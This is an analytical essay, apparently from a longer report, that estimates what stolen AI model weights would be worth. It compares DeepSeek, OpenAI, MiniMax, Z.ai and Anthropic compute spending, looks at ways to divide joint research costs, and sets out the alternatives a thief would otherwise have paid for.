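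The $294,000 figure understates the cost of building R1 because it leaves out V3. DeepSeek started with V3's pre-trained weights and trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Someone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3's pre-training and context extension, which brings the total to almost $5.9 million, excluding experiments.

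The right cost figure for valuing a theft depends on whether the thief already has V3. Anyone can download V3, so if R1 had been kept secret, a thief who stole it in 2025 would have saved only the cost of the additional training and the research needed to make that training work. If V3 had also been secret, the thief would have saved the cost of V3 too.

DeepSeek also used an early R1 model to write examples for V3's post-training. Because each model contributed to the other, adding their full development costs together counts some work twice.

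### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek published a training cost for V3 but not for V4, which it released on 24 April 2026. Neither the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), nor the model card, a short summary published with the release (DeepSeek, 2026), gives the GPU-hours or a cost.

The published details allow a rough estimate of the pre-training cost of the larger version, V4-Pro. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. If DeepSeek's chips worked at the same speed as they did for V3, that is about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The estimate could be well off, because DeepSeek changed the model's design and training method and may have used different chips.

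It also covers only pre-training, and it can be hard to say where a final run begins and ends, as V4's post-training shows. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them, a form of distillation within one company. An accountant could count the specialists as part of the final run, because the released model learned directly from them, or exclude them as earlier models that happened to be useful. DeepSeek faced the same choice with the R1 model that generated examples for V3, and the 5,000 GPU-hours it reported suggest it left that model out.

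V4's training was also less smooth. DeepSeek reported "notable instability challenges" and had to roll back to earlier copies of the weights. The developer still pays for the computing lost in a rollback, even though its results don't survive in the final weights. A count of all the hours on the cluster would include this cost, which an estimate based on the number of tokens would miss.

GPU-hours would also miss some other costs. To train V4 to use software tools, DeepSeek built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated practice computers) at once. Much of that work runs on ordinary processors, which don't appear in a GPU count.

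### What a thief of V3 would have gained

Suppose DeepSeek had kept V3's weights secret and someone had stolen them in December 2024. Each of the published figures would be the right measure of the thief's saving only under particular conditions:

| Figure | What it measures | When a thief would have saved this much |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Final run at rental prices | The thief already had the data, methods and staff, and would have rented the chips |
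| $17 million to $28 million | Final run plus Lambert's estimate of the experiments | The thief would have had to repeat the experiments |
| $36 million | A year's rent for the cluster | The thief would have rented the same cluster for a year to develop V3 |
| $500 million | A year of DeepSeek's operations | The thief would have built and run a similar company just to get V3 |
| $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers | Never, because the thief would have owned the servers afterwards |

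The $5.6 million would understate what the stolen weights were worth to almost any thief. Lambert argues that the figure could be taken at face value if DeepSeek had released V3's full training data and code, since others could then repeat the run without repeating the research. DeepSeek described its methods in detail but did not release the data. A company that wanted to keep its weights secret would probably have disclosed less about its methods too, leaving a rival with more experiments to run and making the theft more valuable.

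Stealing V3's weights would probably have saved an established AI company without a comparable model tens of millions of dollars. It would have saved less for a company like Anthropic, which already had a model that Amodei considered better. A thief who couldn't rent chips would also not have needed to raise about $65 million for a cluster of 2,048, at the $32,000 per chip implied by the SemiAnalysis estimate.

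DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download, so rivals didn't need to steal them and DeepSeek had no exclusivity to lose. V3 is therefore a good test case for how to count a model's cost, but there was no theft to use as a check on estimates of the thief's gain or the owner's loss.

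## How much do developers spend beyond the final run?

Early estimates put a developer's spending on research compute at about twice the cost of the final run. Company accounts published since then suggest it is roughly 4 to 10 times that cost. Most of the gap arises because the early estimates cover single projects, while the accounts cover all of a company's research compute, including work that never led to a released model. Neither figure includes salaries or purchased data.

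### Early estimates from single projects

When Cottier and colleagues estimated total development costs in 2024, they had little public information about what frontier developers spent on experiments. They multiplied the computing used in the final run by a factor meant to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They gave the factor a 90% chance of lying between 1.2 and 4, with a midpoint (geometric mean) of about 2.2.

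The evidence for this range came from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general use of its AI hardware. Developing OPT-175B took about twice as much computing as its final run alone. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the whole project took about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run. The OPT-175B team was copying GPT-3, so unlike a frontier developer, it already knew that the basic method worked.

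For GPT-4, the factor of 2.2 raises the amortised cost from $40 million for the final run to about $90 million for hardware over the whole development. Staff and energy add to that. Across the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied this way, hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development cost, which would put GPT-4's total at roughly $140 million to $190 million, or 3.5 to 4.8 times the cost of the final run. These estimates depend on the factor of 2.2, so they are not evidence for it.

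Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of contributors to each model by the fraction of their time they were assumed to spend on it and by typical pay. GPT-4 had 284 named contributors. With the median assumptions of 20% of a full-time job and $330,000 a year in pay and benefits, the team cost about $19 million a year. The fraction of time is little more than a guess, with a range of 5% to 80%, and much of the pay is company stock, which is hard to value. Excluding stock, staff made up about a fifth to a third of the total.

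The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high for a typical frontier model. Google's paper on the model listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and Google's own chips made the computing unusually cheap. Cottier and colleagues don't recommend this method of estimating costs as a default until better data on AI development is available.

### What three companies spent

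Some of that data is now available. Epoch AI first estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those amounts with the estimated cost of the final runs for each company's released models.

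| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Total-to-final-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About 10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About 4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About 8 |

The ratio of total development cost to final run cost is 1 divided by the final run's share of the total. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs and $4.5 billion on other research computing. The $4.5 billion would pay for more than 11 extra runs at the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5.

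OpenAI's $5 billion is less certain than the other two totals. It comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research computing in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the ratio 12.5. The ratio also depends on the cost of GPT-4.5, which accounts for most of the final-run spending. The 80% range for that run is $200 million to $750 million, and OpenAI's ratio would be about 17 at the low end and about 6 at the high end.

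The Chinese totals come from stock exchange filings, but they have problems too. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies, and Z.ai also owns some equipment, so its true ratio may be higher than 8.

Two Epoch AI analyses conflict on how much MiniMax spent on research compute, though both rely on the company's listing documents. Denain and Wu give $141 million over twelve months, while a separate breakdown gives $142 million for just the last nine of those months. If the second figure is right, MiniMax may have spent as much as $190 million in the full year, and its ratio would be about 6.

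### Estimating the final runs

Denain and Wu mostly used the rental method to price the final runs, starting from the FLOP counts in Epoch AI's database. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

The price and utilisation were unknown, so the estimate uses ranges: $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. Across these ranges, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 chips would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

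To see how this uncertainty affects the shares, Denain and Wu ran a simulation like the one behind the intervals for GPT-4, with 50,000 random draws. Each draw applied the same price and utilisation to every model, because they thought these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. As a result, an overestimate for one model doesn't cancel an underestimate for another, and the intervals are wider than they would be with separate draws.

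The method's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is close to the reported figure. With the midpoint of the utilisation range and the chip speed that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit training, it gives 2.63 million GPU-hours for pre-training, while DeepSeek reported 2.66 million. The closeness is partly luck, but it suggests that the middle of the range is sensible for a Chinese developer using H800s.

The assumptions for reinforcement learning are less certain. Chips spend much of this stage generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of about three, so the estimated cost of the stage would too. The lower range would make final runs a larger share of the total for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

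Developers pay for a model's computing months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For instance, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, and the choice of lag matters for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, moving the spending period back another quarter would cut the total by about 24% and lower OpenAI's ratio from 10 to 8.

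### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax's low ratio depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video generators. The company hasn't published enough to calculate the training compute of Hailuo 02, so Denain and Wu estimated that the compute cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They thought this reasonable for a product line that brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025.

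If the whole Hailuo family is left out of the final runs, the final runs' share of research compute falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. Research compute is then about 8 times final-run compute, almost the same ratio as Z.ai's. The 90% interval for the share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which corresponds to ratios of about 16 and 4.

Denain and Wu point out that this calculation overcorrects, because it removes the final video runs but keeps all the experiments behind them. If video took the same share of research compute as it did of revenue, the ratio for MiniMax's other models would be about 5.5. Any ratio from 4 to 8 seems defensible for MiniMax, and the intervals are too wide to say with confidence that MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI differ. It is much safer to conclude that final runs took less than half of each company's research compute.

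### Why the ratios are higher than 2.2

Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work behind one model. A company's accounts also include spending on basic research, projects for later models and failed ideas. Some of this spending has little to do with making a model more capable. For example, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It is a separate problem to decide how much of this shared work to attribute to any one set of stolen weights.

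Unreleased models and failed runs push the ratio up further. If a company trains a large model, is disappointed and never releases it, the whole cost counts as research compute and none of it as final runs. If a run with a budget of $100 million fails 40% of the way through and the developer has to start again, the developer pays $140 million for released weights that come from a $100 million run. The ratio is then 1.4, even without counting experiments. Developers rarely publish what their failures cost, so the totals for all three companies include failed runs without listing them separately.

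Developers also use existing models to write training examples for new ones, as DeepSeek did with R1 for V3's post-training. Producing this synthetic data takes computing, which Denain and Wu count as research and not as part of the final run. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data will have a higher ratio, even if the data saves money elsewhere.

Some of the money pays for idle chips. A company that reserves thousands of chips for a year pays for them even while researchers fix a bug or decide what to try next. But during a final run, engineers work hard to keep every chip busy. The ratio of research to final runs is therefore higher in dollars than in FLOP.

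The ratio of total research compute to the final run can be much larger in dollars than in FLOP. Suppose a company spends $10 million on research compute, including $1 million on the final run, and its chips are half as productive during the rest of the research. The other $9 million then buys only as much arithmetic as $4.5 million would in the final run, so the ratio is 10 in dollars but 5.5 in FLOP. Dollars are the better unit for valuing stolen weights because a thief who would otherwise have rented the chips saves the full rental cost, including idle hours.

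Growth probably also raises the ratio, because a company that triples its computing every year is always paying for experiments whose results will appear in later, larger models. The one-quarter lag corrects for only part of this. If growth slowed, the ratio would probably fall even if the company did research the same way.

It is less clear whether research has become more expensive relative to final runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing each of 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Among those that took significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. If computing per dollar also grows about 1.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, the cost of developing such an improvement would have risen by only about 45% a year,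 while the cost of final runs grew 2.4-fold a year over a similar period. If research spending has kept pace with final runs, that is more likely because companies try many more ideas than because each idea costs more to test.

### Salaries and data

Company accounts also roughly indicate how much staff and purchased data add to the cost of research compute. Epoch AI sorted three developers' expenses into broad categories. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from their filings, while the Anthropic figures come from press reports in late 2025 and are rougher.

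| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Everything else | Included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
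| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Staff cost 34% as much as research compute at MiniMax and 39% as much at Z.ai, counting everyone on the payroll, from researchers to sales staff. Cottier and colleagues found higher proportions for research staff alone, who made up 29% to 49% of total development cost and so cost 41% to 96% as much as the hardware and energy.

Much of the difference probably comes from compute costs. Cottier and colleagues used amortised costs, which are about half of rental prices on average, and assumed a total-to-final-run ratio of only 2.2. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and its accounts include every hour it paid for. Pay also differs between Chinese and American companies. For a developer that rents its chips, a reasonable first guess is that staff add about a third to the cost of research compute. A laboratory with famous researchers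 or cheap chips of its own would need a larger addition.

The cost of purchased data is harder to estimate. Developers may pay publishers for licences and hire people to label examples or write model answers. Cottier and colleagues left this cost out of their estimates, and the Epoch AI breakdown has no line for it. Any data that MiniMax and Z.ai bought probably falls under "everything else", along with marketing, offices and other overheads. If so, MiniMax spent at most $86 million on data and Z.ai at most $48 million, and presumably both spent much less.

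Staff and computing costs already include some data work, because engineers who collect and clean text are on the payroll and generating synthetic data uses research compute. Adding a separate allowance for all data work would count some of it twice.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The most recent of these accounts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion it spent in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

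Most of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in six months went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of that spending, by Anthropic's estimate. If the rest counts as research, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research compute in that period, more than OpenAI's research compute spending in all of 2024.

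This split separates spending on research from spending on serving customers, but it doesn't separate final runs from other research, so it doesn't give the ratio of total development cost to final-run cost. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI in 2024 (9.6%), Anthropic would have spent nearly $600 million on them in the half-year, spread over several models. That is a guess based on another company's spending two years earlier.

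The prospectus figures also set an upper limit on staff costs. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the half-year and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting compute and infrastructure leaves $8 billion for everything else, including salaries, shares given to employees, sales and any purchased data. Research staff must have cost less than that, and probably much less.

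The total compute bill is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model, because it also varies with the number of customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the figure rose to 58 cents the next quarter. These changes reflect sales growth as well as research spending.

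The companies themselves may provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. The 6% figure for safety work, which covers one week in July, comes from this effort. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also estimated that research carried out by AI used about 12% of its research compute that week. Neither figure isolates final runs, but a developer that can measure those categories could presumably measure final runs too. OpenAI's own share sale, which Parekh expects in 2027, could update the estimate for 2024.

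### Scaling up DeepSeek-V3

Dividing the $5.576 million cost of V3's final run by the shares for the three companies shows what its research compute might have been:

| Share taken from | Calculation | Implied research compute for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $5.576 million ÷ 0.226 | $25 million |
| Z.ai | $5.576 million ÷ 0.123 | $45 million |
| OpenAI | $5.576 million ÷ 0.096 | $58 million |

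DeepSeek could have done that much computing. At $2 an hour, $25 million to $58 million buys 12 million to 29 million GPU-hours, or a year's use of 1,400 to 3,300 chips. The cluster that trained V3 was within that range, and DeepSeek also had other chips.

Adding about a third for staff brings the range to roughly $33 million to $78 million, excluding any purchased data. The estimate based on V3's own cluster and team was $30 million to $45 million. The two ranges overlap from roughly $33 million to $45 million, which is somewhat reassuring because they use almost entirely different evidence.

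The lower estimate is probably closer for V3 itself, since DeepSeek seems to have lost little to failed runs. OpenAI's ratio also reflects a much larger frontier research programme, including work on video and other products. The top of the range is better read as the cost of V3's final run plus a share of the other research a company like DeepSeek was doing at the time, including work on the reasoning methods behind R1.

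## How much of that research spending belongs to the stolen weights?

There is no single correct share, because most research serves several models. Dividing OpenAI's 2024 research compute by four simple rules gives costs for GPT-4.5 ranging from $400 million to $5 billion. About $2 billion seems the easiest to defend, since it counts the final run in full and a third of the other research. Someone who stole GPT-4.5's weights would have had a model that benefited from years of research, but OpenAI would have kept the knowledge and could have used it again.

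### The argument for counting everything

Before a final run, researchers have to decide how many layers to give the network, what mixture of data to train it on, how fast to adjust the weights, and much else. They settle many of these questions by experiment, and the answers all affect the final weights. Someone who rented $400 million worth of chips without knowing the answers would probably get a much worse model than GPT-4.5, and might get nothing usable.

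*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, calls this kind of knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 because of better algorithms. At that rate, a builder whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing, and a $400 million run would cost $3.2 billion. Few serious competitors are that far behind, because they can read published papers and hire people who have worked elsewhere. But even a builder only eight months behind would have to spend $800 million.

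If the final run was worth doing only because of the earlier research, that research is as much a part of the model's cost as the run. By this argument, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research compute in 2024 belongs in the cost of GPT-4.5.

### The argument against

If a thief had copied GPT-4.5, OpenAI could still have used what it learned from its experiments in later models, which is partly why it ran them. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) write in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that the research for GPT-5 probably informs GPT-6 as well. They found "no conceptually clean way" to attribute part of OpenAI's research and development spending to GPT-5. They would have had to decide whether to include the work on two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, and whether to include failed experiments that didn't directly change how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

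Some of the 2024 spending had little to do with GPT-4.5. OpenAI also released GPT-4o, several reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo during the period that Epoch AI matched to that year's budget.

The knowledge is also a distinct asset that a thief would usually have to steal separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights and raw datasets from their definition of algorithmic insights. A company can keep its weights in one file on a guarded server, but its insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, so someone could copy the file without learning what the researchers said to each other about it.

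Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The share of research cost to count therefore depends partly on what a thief can learn from the weights.

### What comes with the file

| Asset | Does a thief of the weights get it? |
|---|---|
| A working model | Yes, if they have suitable hardware |
| The architecture | Mostly, because the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers reveal much of the design |
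| A base for further training | Yes |
| The training data | No, apart from passages the model has memorised |
| The training code and settings | No |
| The record of failed experiments | No |
| The ability to build the next generation | Only to the extent that the architecture and the model's outputs help |

Outsiders were in a similar position when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* explains that anyone could download the weights, but DeepSeek had not released the datasets or the training code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild both so that other people could make similar or better models. The project's code page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, includes scripts for training models and generating synthetic data. The project's contributors had an advantage over an ordinary thief because DeepSeek had also published a description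 of its method, but they still had to recreate the data and the code.

A base for further training can still be very valuable. The successful training that turned V3 into R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3 did. A thief with a strong base model and a good post-training method could make a similar improvement without pre-training anything. But once the base model became outdated, the thief would need to steal another or learn to train one.

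A thief could instead steal research insights without the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. A thief who had obtained the core techniques before their publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful. The researchers therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, provided that the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

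A strong objection to assigning all the research spending to the weights is that the research records can be stolen separately. Suppose one thief copies the weights and another copies the records. If the owner has already counted the full $5 billion as the cost of the weights, it has no spending left to assign to the records, even though they may be the greater loss. If it counts the research spending again, it claims for the same money twice.

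It is harder to say how much of the research a thief effectively gets. A fraudster who only wants to run the model benefits from the research without having to understand it, and doesn't need the data, the code or the failed experiments. A rival laboratory gets the same working model, but to build its own models it would also want those, and they don't come with the weights.

### Why a joint cost has no correct division

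Suppose a bakery spends $9,000 on trial batches to develop a new dough, then uses it for bread, rolls and pizza bases. The flour in each loaf is a direct cost of the bread. The $9,000 is a joint cost, because the bakery spent it once for all three products.

The baker could assign $3,000 to each product. If bread brings in two-thirds of the sales, she could assign $6,000 to bread and $1,500 to each of the others. If she developed the dough for bread and only later thought of the rolls and pizza, she might assign all $9,000 to bread. Nothing about how she developed the dough makes one of these answers correct.

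Whichever method she uses, the shares should add up to $9,000. If she tells one insurer that the bread recipe cost $9,000 to develop and another that the pizza recipe did too, she has claimed for the same trial batches twice.

A developer's research spending is harder to divide than the baker's, because nobody knows in advance how many models will use the research. Sales are a poor basis for dividing it, since customers often pay one subscription for several models.

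### Four ways to divide OpenAI's 2024 budget

Epoch AI estimated from documents shown to investors that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute. About $480 million of that went to final training runs, with about $400 million for GPT-4.5 (the earlier estimate of $390 million, rounded up) and $80 million for all the other released models. The remaining $4.52 billion went to other research.

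| Rule | Calculation | Cost assigned to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost only | Final run alone | $400 million |
| Research shared over three model generations | $400 million + ($4.52 billion ÷ 3) | $1.9 billion |
| Research divided by share of final-run cost | $5 billion × ($400 million ÷ $480 million) | $4.2 billion |
| Whole budget | All research compute | $5 billion |

The $400 million is too low even as a direct cost, because Epoch AI left out derisking runs, the smaller experiments that prepare for a large run. OpenAI presumably did some of these specifically for GPT-4.5. If those runs used a tenth of the other research compute, the direct cost would be about $850 million. Only OpenAI's records could settle this. A careful accountant would first trace as much research as possible to particular models, then divide only the remainder among them.

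The three generations in the second rule are an assumption, because OpenAI has not said how long its research stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. GPT-4.5's cost would be $2.7 billion if the research served two generations and $1.3 billion if it served five.

The second rule also leaves out research from before 2024 that GPT-4.5 relied on. If OpenAI produced one generation a year and its research spending tripled each year, adding a third of the research spending from each of the two previous years would raise the estimate by about $700 million, to $2.6 billion. But the rule also assigns none of the 2024 research to GPT-4o, Sora Turbo or the other models released alongside GPT-4.5, and correcting for that would lower the estimate. The two errors offset each other at least partly, which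 is one reason to treat $1.9 billion as a rough central estimate.

Dividing research spending in proportion to each model's final-run cost requires only numbers from the budget, but it assumes that a model with an expensive final run also needed a lot of research. If, as Epoch AI assumed, the final training of OpenAI's reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the models they started from, this rule would assign them very little of the research cost. Yet learning how to train a model to reason was probably one of OpenAI's main research projects that year. GPT-5's final run was also probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more computing to develop once experiments are included.

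Assigning the whole budget to GPT-4.5 would make sense only if OpenAI had done no research for any other purpose, which is clearly false.

The choice of rule affects the estimate far more than the uncertainty about the cost of GPT-4.5's final run does. Across the 80% range for that cost, $200 million to $750 million, the three-generation figure ranges only from about $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion, and the figure based on final-run cost ranges from $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion.

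Sevilla and colleagues used a different, time-based method for GPT-5. They assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and counted all the company's research and development spending in the four months before GPT-5 came out. The total was about $5 billion, which they offered only as an illustration. A time window is easy to apply and doesn't count any month twice if each window starts where the last one ended. But this window leaves out all research done before April, including any that went into GPT-5, and counts everything done during the four months, even research for other models.

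Sevilla and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit across all its products during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, less than half the $5 billion. A developer may or may not recover the rest through later models, so even a careful division of research costs doesn't show what a particular model was worth to its owner.

### What if someone steals two models?

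To test the four rules, suppose a thief steals GPT-4.5 and then its successor. Suppose also, for simplicity, that OpenAI trained the successor for another $400 million, with its 2024 research and no new research. OpenAI would then have spent $5.4 billion in total, so its combined claims for the two models should not exceed that.

| Rule | GPT-4.5 | Successor | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost only | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
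| Research shared over three generations | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Research divided by share of final-run cost | $4.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Whole budget to date | $5.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

The direct-cost rule can't count anything twice, because each final run produces its own model. But it leaves out the shared research, no matter how many models the thief takes.

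Spreading the research spending over three generations also passes the test. The two claims cover two-thirds of the spending and leave $1.5 billion for a third model. The rule would fail if the owner kept making claims after the third generation, so whoever applies it has to record how much of the spending earlier claims have covered.

Dividing research by final-run cost fails in a less obvious way. GPT-4.5 accounts for 83% of final-run spending when the first theft happens, but once its successor exists, each of the two models accounts for only 45%. The second claim is then $2.5 billion, which brings the total to $1.2 billion more than OpenAI spent. OpenAI could fix this by reducing the first claim to $2.5 billion as well, but it would then owe a $1.7 billion refund to whoever had already paid that claim. The rule is hard to use in practice because the cost assigned to one model falls whenever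 the developer trains another.

Counting the whole budget each time gives a total nearly twice the true spending. The excess would also be $5 billion with OpenAI's actual budgets, which include new research every year. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion in research compute for 2025, on top of the $5 billion in 2024. If OpenAI claimed everything since the start of 2024 for each year's leading model, it would claim $5 billion for the 2024 model and $14 billion for the 2025 model, a total of $19 billion against $14 billion in spending. Claiming only one year's budget for each model would avoid the double counting, but the 2025 claim would then leave out the earlier research that the model relied on.

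Passing this test only ensures that the owner doesn't claim more than it spent. A particular thief might still save far less than $1.9 billion by stealing GPT-4.5.

### Do failed runs count?

Failed runs belong in the owner's cost of development, because nobody could have known beforehand which runs would fail. Suppose each idea a team tests costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of working. On average, the team will test five ideas for each one that works, so a success costs $50 million. Counting only the successful test would leave out the $40 million spent on the other four.

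Oil companies face the same problem with dry wells. American accounting rules let them choose between two methods. Under one, a company includes what it spent on dry exploratory wells in the cost of finding its oil. Under the other, it expenses that spending immediately and counts only the successful wells as assets. Both methods have survived for decades, which suggests that the right treatment of failures depends on the purpose of the figure.

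How much of the research spending to count toward a stolen model depends on what the other builder already knows. A builder who knows which of the five ideas works can test that one for $10 million and skip the four failures that cost the owner $40 million. A builder who doesn't know should expect to pay the full $50 million, though perhaps for different failures.

A thief who gets only the weights is somewhere in between. They can use a model that includes the successful idea without paying for any tests. They may be able to see the idea in the file and reuse it if it is a change to the architecture, but probably not if it is a better way to filter data. Either way, they don't learn about the four ideas that failed, so they may waste money on some of them when they try to build the next model.

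Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier avoid such costs. If followers can learn what works from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6% and OpenAI's was 9.6%, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it comes from only three companies and the estimates are rough. The evidence doesn't support a claim that followers can skip nearly all the failures.

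Different kinds of failure call for different treatment. Valuers would probably leave out the cost of a blunder, such as a run that crashed because someone entered the wrong setting. An abandoned music generator might have cost a great deal without contributing anything to a stolen language model. If a failed experiment taught the owner something it will use for years, the cost is joint and needs to be divided like the rest of the research spending.

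No published figure separates these cases, so any estimate of the effect on GPT-4.5 is a guess. If failures took half of OpenAI's other research compute, leaving them out would reduce the three-generation figure from $1.9 billion to about $1.2 billion.

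## What would the thief have had to spend instead?

A thief saves the cost of the cheapest other way to get an equally useful model. A company that could have paid for access might save a few million dollars, while a government that would have had to build its own laboratory might save more than the model owner's whole budget. The saving also shrinks quickly. A year after a $100 million final training run, a competent builder could probably match its result for $10 million to $35 million, and many thieves could download a comparable model for free.

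### The cheapest other route

A thief's avoided cost depends on the alternatives. Someone who wants a model as good as the stolen one usually has up to five other ways to get it:

- do all the research independently
- imitate published methods and skip some of the experiments
- distil a model that is on sale
- download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published
- pay the owner for access

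The calculation takes the cheapest of these and subtracts what the thief still has to spend to use the stolen copy:

Avoided cost = cost of the cheapest other route − cost of putting the stolen copy to use

Subtracting running costs matters mainly when the thief would otherwise have paid for access, because the owner's price includes chips and electricity that the thief would have to supply. If the thief would otherwise have run its own model, the running costs cancel out. The formula leaves out the cost of the break-in and the risk of getting caught.

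Valuing the weights by the spending the thief avoided also assumes that the thief would otherwise have paid for the alternative. If a model is worth $5 million to a gang and the cheapest alternative costs $50 million, the gang would have gone without. It avoids no spending by stealing the model, but it gains $5 million in value. The value of a theft to the thief is therefore the smaller of the model's value to them and the cost of their cheapest alternative.

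Without the theft, the thief might have had to spend less than the cost of the owner's final training run or more than the owner's total development budget. It could have spent less if it already had most of what it needed, or if it could read about things the owner had paid to discover. It could have needed more because the owner started with experienced staff, the results of earlier research and other advantages that the budget didn't include.

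### Three thieves and one model

Suppose a model's owner spent $100 million on the final training run and $900 million on other research, including staff. The weights leak on the day of release, when no open-weight model is as good. Three thieves each get a copy, and each would otherwise have paid for the cheapest alternative available to it. All the sums below are assumptions.

The first thief is a frontier rival whose base model is as strong as the stolen one, but its finished product is worse at writing software. The rival could fix this with $5 million of experiments and $15 million of further training, so the theft saves it $20 million, a fifth of the cost of the final run. That figure is plausible for an upgrade, since DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% of the GPU-hours that V3 had taken. If the rival's base model were weaker, it would need a new final run, and the theft would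 save it more than $100 million.

The follower has plenty of chips but less know-how. It could rent the chips out, so each hour on them costs it the market rent. Repeating all the research would cost it $1 billion. It could skip two-thirds of the experiments by reading papers and hiring people from other laboratories, which would reduce the research cost to $300 million. Its methods are less efficient, so its final run would take 50% more computing than the owner's and cost $150 million. Imitation would therefore cost $450 million.

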